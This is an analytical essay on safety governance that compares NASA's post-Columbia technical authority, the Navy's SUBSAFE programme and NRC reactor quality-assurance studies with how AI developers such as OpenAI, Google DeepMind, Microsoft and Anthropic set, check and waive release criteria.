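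NASA largely accepted the diagnosis. Its *Organizational Structure*, part of a later internal review, concluded that the agency's safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence.

### The Navy's SUBSAFE programme

The Board based its proposal partly on the US Navy's submarines. On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern United States, killing everyone aboard. Shipyards had built its nuclear plant to very exacting tolerances. But Vice Admiral Bernard Austin, president of the court of inquiry, testified that workers treated the design criteria for the non-nuclear parts as goals rather than requirements (*What Sank The Thresher*, Invention & Technology).

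Two months later the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding and ensure that a submarine can recover from it. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could go and how it could manoeuvre until it had passed a new certification. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Was Thresher Ready for Sea* concludes that such a programme could have prevented the loss. The article draws on records the Navy began to release in 2020 after a lawsuit.

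SUBSAFE divides the work among three groups. Programme managers build and maintain the submarines within a budget. An engineering office in the Naval Sea Systems Command has authority over the technical requirements, as its head, Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, explained to Congress. A separate organisation verifies compliance. If a programme manager wants to adapt a requirement, both the technical authority and the compliance organisation must approve, so the auditors can block an exception but cannot grant one alone.

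The compliance organisation also owns some of the processes that it monitors, much as a nuclear plant's quality department does.

NASA knew about this arrangement before it lost Columbia. Its *NNBE Interim Report*, from a joint study with the Navy, listed the main features of the submarine programme, including minimal use of waivers, a separate compliance organisation and a central technical authority. The report was dated 20 December 2002, less than four weeks before Columbia's last launch.

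| Power | Shuttle programme in 2003 | The Board's recommendation | SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own technical requirements | The programme | Independent technical authority | Engineering office outside the programme |
| Grant waivers | The programme | Independent technical authority | Engineering office, with the compliance organisation's agreement |
| Verify compliance | Safety staff paid largely by the programme | Separately funded safety organisation | Separate compliance organisation |

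No SUBSAFE-certified submarine has sunk. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 21 more in the 63 years since the Thresher sank. It has lost one at sea, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. The Navy's view is that the programme would not have prevented that loss, so the loss is not evidence for or against SUBSAFE.

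The programme cannot account for all of the drop in submarine losses, because submarines, training and navigation also improved after 1963. The Board's comparison of rocket launches has the same problem. Air Force launches checked by the independent Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial launches, but the rockets and their operators may have differed in other ways. The submarine evidence is stronger because the drop was so large and has lasted so long. Even so, on a page published by NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme, Rear Admiral Moises DelToro warned in 2016 against "ignorance, arrogance and complacency".

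The Navy also has the advantage that its requirements can be met. The Board described SUBSAFE's as clearly documented and achievable, which makes it possible to refuse most waivers. NASA required that the Shuttle's tank shed no foam, but did not know how to make such a tank. An independent owner of that requirement would have had to ground the Shuttle, grant waivers, or replace the requirement with one that NASA could meet, such as a maximum size for debris and a heat shield tough enough to survive it. Replacing the requirement would probably have been best, but it needed engineering work that the programme had not done.

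### How NASA carried out the recommendations

NASA's first version, set out in a July 2005 policy, stayed fairly close to the Board's design. The agency's chief engineer held the technical authority and delegated it to "warrant holders", named experts each responsible for a technical discipline or a system such as the orbiter. They set and waived technical requirements, drew on a separate agency fund and did not report to programme managers. On human safety they had the same authority as programme managers, and disputes between the two went to headquarters.

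In 2006 NASA's new head, Michael Griffin, began moving the authority into the existing engineering departments at the agency's centres. He explained in an email that April that engineers would certify that the requirements were good enough for safe flight, programme managers would certify that they had met the requirements, and safety and mission assurance staff would certify that the managers had complied. This kept the Board's separation between responsibility for a rule and checking compliance with it, and managers still could not change critical technical requirements.

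The engineers were now closer to the work, but they could find it harder to stay independent because the department that decided on a waiver might also have designed the part. NASA also departed from the Board's separation by dividing technical authority among three groups: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. The safety and mission assurance office owns requirements in areas such as reliability, quality and software assurance, and grants waivers to them, so it writes some of the rules that it checks.

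The new structure did not immediately solve the foam problem. On 27 June 2005 an outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, judged that NASA had not met the Board's recommendation on debris from the tank. NASA launched the Shuttle Discovery a month later, and foam came off again, this time from a different ramp. According to The Space Review's *Foam and the limits of foresight*, the foam loss was not necessarily a surprise, but NASA had not considered the threat severe enough to need special attention.

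A critique published by SpaceRef blamed NASA's leadership for choosing a near-term launch date before engineers had assessed the recommendations in detail or understood the physics of foam loss. It argued that NASA should have considered alternatives, such as a tougher orbiter or a redesigned tank. If it was right, schedule pressure still shaped the decisions that technical authority was supposed to protect from it.

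The Shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia, the last in 2011, and every crew returned safely. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights safely without any improvement.

### One request for a waiver

NASA's procedure for exceptions to the safety office's own requirements is in NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010), known as NASA-STD-8709.20 and amended in 2021. Suppose a NASA centre is building a weather satellite, and a standard owned by the safety office requires an inspector to examine every soldered joint. Technicians have sealed an electronics box with 12 joints unexamined, and opening it could damage the box. (The satellite and its numbers are invented.)

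The technician first tells a supervisor, who agrees that the project needs an exception. They check who owns the requirement and whether it comes from a higher-level requirement that would also need an exception. The safety office owns this requirement, so the project takes the request to the centre's own safety staff. If the engineers owned it, the request would go to them.

On the form, the project team must give the exact wording of the requirement and of its proposed replacement, the reason for the request, how long the exception needs to last, and a figure for the change in risk. If one in 1,000 uninspected joints fails, and one in 10,000 inspected joints, then skipping inspection raises the chance that at least one of the 12 joints fails from 0.12% to about 1.2%. The team offers to shake the sealed box in a test that would expose three-quarters of the weak joints, which would cut the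 1.2% to about 0.3%.

The safety staff then check whether they may handle the request locally. Only the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance can approve exceptions to certain rules, including those for crewed spacecraft and orbital debris. The chief also decides the request when somebody has filed a dissenting opinion against a local decision. Neither condition applies to the satellite, so the request stays at the centre.

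Specialists review the solder, the test and the calculations, and each writes an evaluation that stays in the file. At least two people must sign for each technical authority involved, one to confirm that the project has described the risk properly and one to confirm that the request fits NASA policy. The centre's safety director checks the file, and the centre's director approves or rejects the request. On large programmes of several linked projects, such as the Space Station, the host centre's safety director decides.

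After approval, a manager senior to the person who made the request must separately accept the risk on behalf of the government before the satellite can fly with the box. The standard states that the technical authority's signature does not imply acceptance of the risk. The project's managers therefore cannot excuse themselves from the inspection, and the safety side cannot commit them to a risk they do not want to run. This improves on the foam decisions of 2002, when the programme controlled both steps.

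If the centre rejects the request, the project can appeal through its senior managers to headquarters. There the chief of safety decides or passes the request to NASA's associate administrator, who can also hear an appeal if the chief refuses. So the final decision can rest with an official who also has launch schedules and budgets to consider. Once a manager has accepted the risk, the centre must send headquarters a copy within ten days, and NASA keeps the file permanently.

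For urgent work, the senior safety official and the senior manager at the site can sign an exception that covers only the immediate operation. They first analyse the risk and try to reach the usual decision-makers, who later review the exception and decide whether it needs the full process.

This procedure would have made the foam decisions harder to hide, but it might not have stopped them. Someone would have had to write down the requirement, the proposed replacement and a number for the risk. Requesters are asked to state how long an exception will last, but the standard sets no maximum and allows a single "fleet" waiver to cover many items of the same design. The organisation that wants the exception normally writes the risk estimate, with help from the centre's safety staff, who then review it. Reviewers could accept a figure like the 99% estimate if they did not ask how many flights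 it left out.

### Four conditions for a safety organisation

David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who advised the Board, argued that a safety organisation has to be independent, involved, informed and informative. It needs independence to challenge managers' assumptions, and it has to be involved in everyday decisions, such as waivers and launch reviews, or its advice will come too late. It must know how people actually do the work, and tell managers things they did not know in time for them to act.

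These conditions are in tension. Safety staff who work outside a project keep their independence but miss the conversations in which engineers admit that a test went badly. If they join the project, they begin to share its deadlines and assumptions. The Board similarly worried that quality staff at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida would become too familiar with the work they were supposed to oversee, because NASA had placed them inside the department that prepared Shuttles for launch.

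Taking part in decisions can also make a safety group less informative. People who help decide on hundreds of waivers have less time to notice that all of them concern the same part, and may be reluctant to report a pattern they helped create. A group that only studies patterns has more time and less to defend, but managers can ignore its reports. NASA's headquarters safety office was outside the programme and took part in the October 2002 review, but it was poorly informed about how often the ramp shed foam, so it reassured managers when it should have warned them.

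The Navy deals with part of this problem by dividing the conditions between two groups. Its requirements engineers can work closely on the submarines because compliance is verified by a separate group, which can stay independent because it does no design work. NASA's safety office tries to meet more of the conditions alone. When its staff at a centre help a project estimate the risk of 12 unexamined joints, they learn more about the box than an outsider could, but are then poorly placed to judge the estimate. A reviewer from another centre would be more independent, but would take longer and know less about how the technicians came to seal the box.

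## What happens when the quality department is held responsible for quality

NASA's safety staff own some rules and approve exceptions to them, but a project's managers still answer for the spacecraft. An organisation can go further and treat its quality group as the owner of both the requirements and the results. When a weld fails, managers then blame the quality manager rather than the people who ran the welding. Under Criterion I of Appendix B in the American nuclear regulations, attaining quality is the line organisation's job. Some of the utilities that built reactors in the 1970s still drifted into treating it, in some form, as the quality group's job.

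### The study that Congress ordered

By 1982 five American reactor projects were notorious for faults in design or construction: Marble Hill in Indiana, Midland in Michigan, Zimmer in Ohio, South Texas, and Diablo Canyon in California. Congress told the NRC to study how to improve quality assurance in reactor construction and to assess five proposals, including more prescriptive design criteria and audits by outside inspectors. Altman, Ankrum and Brach (1984) wrote the agency's reply, *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*, usually cited as NUREG-1055. They wanted to know why some projects had gone badly wrong while others had not, and why the utilities and the NRC had been slow to notice.

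Between November 1982 and August 1983, the study teams spent about five days at each of six projects, three troubled and three apparently successful. At a typical site they interviewed 40 to 60 people, from top managers to craft workers and inspectors. For Zimmer, they relied on consultants from Torrey Pines Technology, who had interviewed about 100 people and reviewed more than 3,200 documents. The teams ran out of time for a full study of Midland.

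| Project | Owner's earlier reactors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marble Hill | None | Defective and badly patched concrete; the NRC stopped safety-related work |
| South Texas | None | Problems with concrete, backfill and welding; construction staff threatened inspectors |
| Zimmer | None | Faulty welding and masonry, unreliable records |
| Diablo Canyon | One small reactor, built by a contractor | Engineers used the wrong earthquake diagrams |
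| Vogtle (Georgia) | Two | Minor problems only |
| St. Lucie 2 (Florida) | Three | Some missing inspection records, no major problems |
| Palo Verde (Arizona) | None | No major construction problems, then a difficult start-up |

The teams knew which projects had failed before they interviewed anyone, which makes it easy to find bad management at the failures. They checked what people told them against files and other interviews, but did not inspect the plants. The three successes came from about sixty projects without known major problems, and any of the three could have had an undiscovered fault that would have made it a failure.

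### Managers who handed over quality

Altman and colleagues traced the major problems to utility managers who had failed to control the project as a whole, including its planning, purchasing and contractors. They regarded poor craftsmanship mostly as a symptom of this failure. Welders cannot do good work if the materials are missing, the design keeps changing or no inspector comes when a job is ready. One chief executive thought of the company's planned reactor as "just another tea kettle". The owners of Marble Hill, South Texas and Zimmer had successfully built fossil-fuel power plants, and they ran their first nuclear project in much the same way.

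At some projects, managers tacitly left the job of achieving quality to the quality assurance organisation that the NRC had made them set up. They assumed it would take care of certain parts of the project, so they did not manage those parts themselves. When the work turned out badly, some companies fired the quality manager. Altman and colleagues concluded that this was too often the wrong person to fire.

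Such managers blamed the quality staff for poor work without giving them the means to prevent it. At Marble Hill, senior managers had heard that the quality manager might try to build an "empire", and they repeatedly turned down requests for more inspectors. Staff filed many reports of bad concrete from the start of the project. About a year after the NRC issued the construction permit, its inspectors found serious defects, and a month later a former employee of the contractor alleged that workers had improperly patched the surface. The NRC then halted all safety-related construction. The company took about two and a half years to regain permission for all of it.

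At South Texas, three levels of management separated the quality staff on site from the executive responsible for the project, and bad news seemed less serious by the time it reached the top. Construction staff threatened and harassed inspectors, and the NRC substantiated 19 of 31 allegations about the site. In January 1980 the contractor's own quality manager stressed in a lecture that supervisors could review and reverse an inspector's decision.

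Other managers made nearly the opposite mistake. Some treated quality assurance as a requirement they had met once they had a written manual, an independent quality manager and layers of procedures. Others saw it as an enemy because strict inspectors slow down construction. At Zimmer, managers told everyone to spend as little time and money on quality assurance as possible. That utility cannot have relied too heavily on its quality group, but its project failed too.

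The NRC had encouraged the attention to paperwork. N. C. Kist and Associates, consultants who reviewed the agency's methods for the study, found that until 1980 NRC inspectors spent about 16 days a year at each plant under construction and for most of that period concentrated on records. Some utilities took the lack of strong criticism as a sign that nothing was seriously wrong. Even in 1984, NRC inspections covered at most 1 to 2% of the safety-related construction work at a site.

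### More prescriptive design criteria

Congress had asked whether the NRC should write more prescriptive criteria for reactor designs. Altman and colleagues answered that such criteria would not have lessened the problems at any of the five plants. At Midland the builders had not compacted the soil properly, at Marble Hill they had left voids in the concrete, and at Zimmer the welding and masonry were faulty. This work did not meet existing criteria. The South Texas designers had fallen so far behind the builders that finished work got in the way of later designs, and crews had to redo it.

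The error at Diablo Canyon was in the design itself, but a stricter rule would not have prevented it either. The plant's two units were mirror images of each other. The utility sent its earthquake consultant a sketch of Unit 2 without marking which unit it showed. The consultant, who thought the units had the same layout, returned an analysis labelled "Unit 1". The utility's engineers knew the units were mirrored, so they flipped the results for Unit 2. But the original was correct for Unit 2 and the flipped version for Unit 1, so each unit had the other's diagrams. The NRC blamed the utility for handling the data informally and sending it out without an independent review. If the limit on earthquake stress had been tighter, the engineers would have applied it to the same wrong diagrams.

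Altman and colleagues also objected more generally that designers usually have more than one satisfactory way to meet a need, and that a regulator that dictates the method takes over some of the company's responsibility for safety. They preferred the NRC to state what a quality programme must achieve and let the company decide how to achieve it.

All this counts against the idea that better design criteria from a regulator would have rescued these projects, but it doesn't settle whether better internal procedures would have helped. When the NRC ordered the owner of South Texas to explain itself in 1980, it listed unclear procedures and poor acceptance criteria among the causes of the trouble, along with untrained staff and production pressure. A quality group with the power to reject procedures could have sent these back, although inspectors whose supervisors could overrule them might not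 have dared to.

It also mattered who could change a requirement. When a utility applied for a construction permit, it made many promises about its design. It could change any of them without telling the NRC unless the agency had made that promise a condition of the permit. If an inspector found that the construction departed from a promise that was not a condition, the utility could rewrite the promise to match the work. Altman and colleagues recommended that the NRC make selected promises binding conditions of future permits, so that utilities could not loosen important limits on their own. They did not want the limits themselves to be stricter.

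Kist disagreed with the consultants, who thought the rules for quality programmes should be more prescriptive because vague regulations had forced the NRC to publish many guidance documents that nobody had to follow.

The finding may also apply less well to a new technology. Ralph Stein, who ran engineering work for the Department of Energy's planned nuclear waste repository, took 13 management failings from NUREG-1055 and asked which of them his programme might repeat. In *Applying Lessons Learned From Nuclear Power Quality Assurance Experience* (1986), he recalled that the early reactor builders had to develop welding and inspection procedures for the main cooling pipes while already building plants. He expected the repository to face the same difficulty, and warned that work done before accepted standards exist is especially prone to quality problems. Builders knew how to pour sound concrete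 by the time of the five troubled projects, but where nobody yet knows what counts as sound work, a missing criterion could easily do more damage than poor management of the existing ones.

### Inspectors inside construction at St. Lucie 2

Florida Power and Light, which built St. Lucie 2, put its quality control inspectors inside the construction organisation. The company believed that craft workers and inspectors would get on better if both worked for the same managers, who told everyone to "do it right the first time".

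A separate quality assurance group checked the inspectors. Its staff watched construction every day, audited the whole project and ran the vault that held the inspection records, so they could see what the inspectors had done. The group also held the company's "N" stamp, the ASME authorisation for certifying nuclear components. The stamp gave the group access to the independent inspector who checked work under the ASME code.

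Under this arrangement, construction workers no longer saw the inspectors as the enemy, but the inspectors and the quality assurance group were often at odds. This conflict was probably better than the earlier one, since both groups were arguing about whether an inspection was good enough and neither had to do the construction work.

The second check did not catch everything. On several occasions, the company had to reinspect a great deal of work because it lacked adequate inspection records. After one NRC inspection, workers had to redo and reinspect 12,000 socket welds, which join small pipes to their fittings. The quality assurance group ran the records vault, so it was well placed to notice the problem with the records sooner.

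St. Lucie 2 was still a success by the standards of the time. The builders went from the first concrete to the cold pressure test in 59 months, 35 months faster than the industry average. But the company had many other advantages. It already had three reactors, one of them almost identical to the new one. An estimated three-quarters of the skilled workers had come from that earlier project. About 75% of the design was complete when major construction began, compared with less than 25% at South Texas.

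Construction managers also had influence over inspectors at South Texas, with much worse results. The utility had none of its own quality inspectors on site until 1980, so nobody independent could see every day that construction supervisors were overriding the contractor's inspectors. The St. Lucie arrangement seems to need both a strong outside check and managers who want to hear about faults.

The other two successful projects also had the line organisation check the work first. At Vogtle, construction coordinators employed by the utility, many of them former inspectors, looked over the work before the formal inspection. At Palo Verde, field engineers had to sign for a job before they called the inspector. These checks helped keep inspectors from directing the work, as they tend to do when builders rely on inspection to find out what is wrong.

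### The 1991 division between managers, workers and assessors

Nuclear specialists outside the United States were moving in the same direction. In a 1991 article in the IAEA's bulletin, *Quality assurance at nuclear power plants*, Frank Hawkins of the US Department of Energy and Nestor Pieroni of the IAEA described the change. In what they called the traditional view, the quality assurance group was responsible for quality and enforced strict compliance with documents, and companies measured success by their procedures and paperwork.

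In the newer view, managers define the requirements, train people and give them what they need. Workers achieve quality by meeting the requirements, and they recommend improvements. Assessors judge how well this is working, identify deficiencies and ensure that someone corrects them. Hawkins and Pieroni wanted assessors to be technically knowledgeable and to care more about how the plant performs than about its documents. They described, for example, maintenance programmes that treated calibrating test equipment as a goal in itself, when it is only one step towards equipment that works.

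Assessors in this scheme have more influence than those in an audit-only function, because they must ensure that corrections are made, but they have no stated power to reject a requirement. Hawkins and Pieroni defined quality as excellence judged by the user's needs, and wrote that people achieve it by consistently meeting the defined requirements. These two ideas conflict in the steam pipe case because the defined limit is wrong. A technically able assessor would have a fair chance of spotting the error, but the managers who defined the limit would decide whether to change it, and they might be under schedule pressure, as the Shuttle's managers were.

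About 30 countries had adopted the IAEA's quality assurance code or used it unofficially, and the agency had begun revising the code and its guides along these lines in 1990. Hawkins and Pieroni reported that countries already applying the new principles were performing satisfactorily. They were promoting the revision and did not name the countries or give figures, so this is weak evidence that the division of roles works. The agency's 2020 publication on quality assurance and quality control keeps the division for technical requirements, which belong to the design authority, but not for the quality programme.

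### The argument from line responsibility

The case against the widest role for quality staff goes roughly as follows:

1. People take less responsibility for their work when another department answers for it.
2. A quality group that answers for a result has a motive to overlook its faults.
3. A quality group does not have enough people or knowledge to own everything it checks.
4. Therefore the line organisation should own both requirements and results, and quality staff should only assess them.

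The premises are all objections to quality staff owning requirements, but the conclusion that they should "only assess" also rules out their approving or rejecting a requirement that someone else owns.

The troubled projects offer some evidence that the line takes less responsibility for quality when the quality department is held responsible for it, since some managers neglected work they thought the quality system would handle. Altman and colleagues also noticed that the successful projects relied mainly on craft workers to get things right, while troubled projects that had recovered relied on a strong quality function.

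Another possible explanation is that managers left quality to the quality group because they did not know how to run a nuclear project, which would also explain why they planned badly and trusted the wrong contractors. Three years after the shutdown, the NRC's regional office gave Marble Hill's quality programme its highest rating. This recovery does not show which explanation is right, because the owner had changed almost everything at once. It had restructured project management and the quality programme, hired many qualified people and put a senior vice-president in charge on site.

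Palo Verde is a better test of how much management matters, because the same utility handled construction well and start-up badly. For construction, it recruited people with nuclear experience and set up a separate division. For the start-up, it put a vice-president with only fossil-fuel experience in charge, and ran into delays and confusion. Altman and colleagues did not attribute the difference to any change in the quality group's role.

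George Coulbourn of Boeing, one of the outside experts who reviewed the study, blamed neither group. He thought most of the utilities' management structures would have coped if regulations, technology and designs had not changed so quickly.

Comparing the projects cannot show which of these explanations is right. Only some quality groups could stop work, and the groups reported to different levels of the company, but Altman and colleagues found that no such arrangement distinguished the troubled projects from the successful ones. With so few projects, they could have missed a moderate effect or found a false one. If a feature occurs at three of seven projects by chance, the probability that those three are the successful ones is 1 in 35. A team that compared 30 such features, all unrelated to success, would have about a 58% chance of finding at least one that matched perfectly.

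Whether approving a requirement weakens the line's responsibility seems to depend on how the approver does it. At the South Texas nuclear project, the utility placed its own staff in the chain that approved the contractor's designs, where everyone had to agree. The work slowed down, and the designs became the joint product of the contractor and the utility, so it was harder to say whose they were. The planners of Palo Verde had studied other nuclear projects and concluded that utilities often wanted to approve everything, so they decided in advance which of the contractor's documents the utility would review and left the rest to the contractor. American drug factories also keep approval separate from ownership.

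**A motive to overlook faults.** This is easy to believe of a company that fires its quality manager whenever the plant turns out badly. Suppose a quality manager finds bad concrete. Reporting it brings a 60% chance of dismissal, while anyone who keeps quiet has a 30% chance that somebody else will find the concrete, and then certain dismissal. Keeping quiet is safer for the manager's career. If the construction manager answers for the concrete instead, the quality manager can report it without losing anything and still risks dismissal by hiding it. (The percentages are invented.)

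However, Altman and colleagues did not report that blame silenced anyone at the plants in their case studies. At several plants, the quality staff knew about the bad work when senior management did not, and at some they had told managers who ignored them.

Approving a limit creates a weaker form of the same conflict, but an outsider can check for this. Altman and colleagues recommended that each project be audited about every two years by inspectors who had no part in the plant's design or construction. The auditors would judge whether the design was technically adequate, as well as whether someone had verified it. In trials at four sites, none of the audits covered everything the NRC wanted. The one at South Texas looked only at programme controls, and the one at Palo Verde checked too little of the hardware. Independent auditors can still miss a bad limit if nobody asks them to look at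 it.

There is good evidence that making the quality department responsible for quality would give it too much work. The troubled utilities gave their quality groups too few people even for ordinary checking. Owning the design would have been far more work, since architect-engineers kept about 25 to 150 design staff on site just to support construction. The quality department would have needed similar expertise, and a company that refused to pay for a few more inspectors was unlikely to pay for that.

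Approving acceptance criteria takes much less work than owning them. Suppose a plant has 10,000 criteria, and owning each one takes an engineer one day a year. At 220 working days a year, that would occupy about 45 engineers permanently. If the quality group instead spent one day reviewing each of the 500 criteria that matter most to safety, it would need a little over two engineer-years, once, plus some time whenever the owners proposed a change. The reviewers could still choose the wrong 500 and miss a dangerous limit among the 9,500 that nobody outside the line organisation had read.

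## Who sets, checks and waives release criteria at AI developers

Nuclear builders and drug factories have quality departments because regulators require them. Most software companies face no such rule, and some release new versions several times a day, too often for a reviewer to approve each one. One solution is to agree on a limit in advance and stop releasing after exceeding it.

### Error budgets

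Google developed a well-known form of this in site reliability engineering (SRE), its practice of having software engineers run its online services. Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded SRE, held that 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost any service. Each step closer to 100% costs far more and benefits users less, according to a Google talk in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*. Product managers and reliability engineers therefore choose a lower target together, such as 99.9%. Over a 30-day month (43,200 minutes), this target allows about 43 minutes of failure, which is the service's error budget. A target of 99.99% would allow about four minutes.

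Suppose one release breaks an online shop's payment page for 30 minutes on the 4th of the month, and another breaks it for 15 minutes on the 19th. Those 45 minutes use up the shop's allowed downtime, so its developers must stop adding features and work on reliability. Nobody has to prove that the next release is risky before holding it back.

Google's *Implementing SLOs* lists the conditions this depends on. Everyone with a stake in the service must have approved its target (the service level objective, or SLO), and the people who have to meet the target must have agreed that they can in normal circumstances. The Shuttle's requirement for a tank that shed no foam would have failed that second condition. The organisation must also commit in writing to using the error budget for its decisions. According to TechBeacon's *SRE in practice*, a company can do all this without a separate SRE team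 if the developers and the product's owner have the discipline to stop releases when the budget is spent.

In ordinary software, the line organisation can help set its own limit and enforce it, because outages are easy to measure, customers soon complain if the limit is too loose, and engineers can often undo a bad release within minutes.

A company deciding whether its AI model could help someone make a biological weapon has none of these advantages. Suppose it will tolerate a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year. If the real chance is one in 100, ten times too high, it will still see no disaster in 99 years out of 100. It therefore cannot wait for failures to use up a budget and has to decide before release, using tests and arguments. The people who judge those arguments have much more discretion than someone counting minutes of downtime.

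### Four safety frameworks

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it then requires. Twelve existed when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each sets capability thresholds, which serve the same purpose as the three-millimetre limit on the weld drawing, although companies mostly write them in words rather than numbers.

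OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for model capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, reviews whether the safeguards are good enough and can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group therefore cannot veto a deployment, although it has technical knowledge that many auditors lack.

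The framework also contains something close to a waiver. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to release a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said that before adjusting its requirements it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. A similar rule in the weld case would let a pipe maker accept a four-millimetre pore because a competitor was already selling pipes with pores that size. The exception makes some sense for AI, since holding back one model achieves less if an equivalent is already available, but it depends on the conduct of the least careful rival.

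That version of the framework dates from 2025. When it published a separate document about its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. A designated internal body must approve a written argument that a model is safe before the company may release it broadly, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" itself. Version 3.1 added a governance section, which the newsletter frontierrisk calls thin in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The newsletter's main criticism is that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited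 accountability to outsiders.

Microsoft's structure resembles NASA's technical authority. Its Office of Responsible AI is separate from the product teams and writes a company-wide standard that they must follow. For the most capable models, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) leaves the deployment decision to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. The chief responsible AI officer reviews changes to the framework, and Microsoft's internal auditors can examine how staff apply it.

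In the table, "unclear" means that the company has not plainly identified who holds the power.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write thresholds and safeguard criteria | Company staff; the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose them | Company staff | Office of Responsible AI writes the general standard; unclear for the most capable models |
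| Approve them | Leadership | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Unclear | Chief responsible AI officer reviews changes |
| Run the tests | Company staff, with some outside testers | Company experts, with some outside testers | Company staff, with some outside help | Company staff |
| Decide on release | Leadership; the board can reverse it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and Trust too | Internal governance body | Responsible executives or their delegates |
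| Waive or reinterpret a criterion | Leadership | Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy; no separate waiver procedure | Unclear | Unclear |
| Audit | No regular outside audit | Internal reviews and a yearly outside review of procedure | Unclear | Internal audit |

All four companies write their own release criteria, and in each, senior executives or an internal body decide whether to release a model. None has an equivalent of the FAA's certificate for each aircraft.

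### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives many of the powers over release criteria to one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and makes sure that the policy has enough staff and money. The officer also receives reports of violations.

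Before the loss of Columbia, one NASA official likewise held several safety roles and ended up reviewing his own work. Anthropic has taken some precautions against this. Staff can report a breach anonymously, and can send the report to an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. But the policy does not specify whom the officer reports to, and the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, who must also consider revenue.

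Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists assess its models and draft a Risk Report, which other staff criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They send the report and the criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, only after making these decisions.

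According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when the company justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk argument, which holds that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already create. The rule is a useful check on the kind of reasoning behind OpenAI's exception, because it takes the decision away from the two people who made the argument.

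Anthropic also changed which of its criteria are binding. Until February 2026 it was committed to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The third version of the policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. It promises to delay models if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have strong safety measures.

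Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, listed this change among the company's failures, describing it as the abandonment of unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. In a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic at least rewrote its commitment openly, whereas the Shuttle's managers kept breaking their foam requirement. But the replacement gives an outside reviewer much less to hold the company to.

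Amodei's best counterexample concerns hacking, a danger for which Anthropic's policy has no threshold. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners, for defending computer systems, until it had stronger safeguards against hacking in June. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. The policy's four thresholds cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Managers chose to be stricter than the written rules, and they could also have released this very valuable product without breaching any of the four thresholds.

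### Changing a criterion instead of waiving it

A NASA project that wants to skip an inspection must fill in a form and state the change in risk. Anthropic's policy has no comparable procedure for exempting a single model from a requirement. When the company's practice has differed from its policy, it has usually disclosed the difference and sometimes revised the policy.

In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) listed several ways it had fallen short during the policy's first year. It finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It had also replaced the test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. That may well have been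 right, and three days is a trivial breach. But the same revision replaced tests that had been specified and board-approved in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough below the thresholds.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed its security standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, so that it no longer had to protect against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was many users getting past the safeguards, and that theft by a few insiders would add little to it. As in the tablet example, the reason could be sound, but the change came just when the standard was about to apply.

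The threshold for automated research has had the most consequential revisions. It is meant to warn that AI systems are speeding up the development of better ones, which could leave less time to check each new model. Under the policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, a year of progress at the normal rate is worth a ninefold increase in computing power, so a year at double the rate is worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

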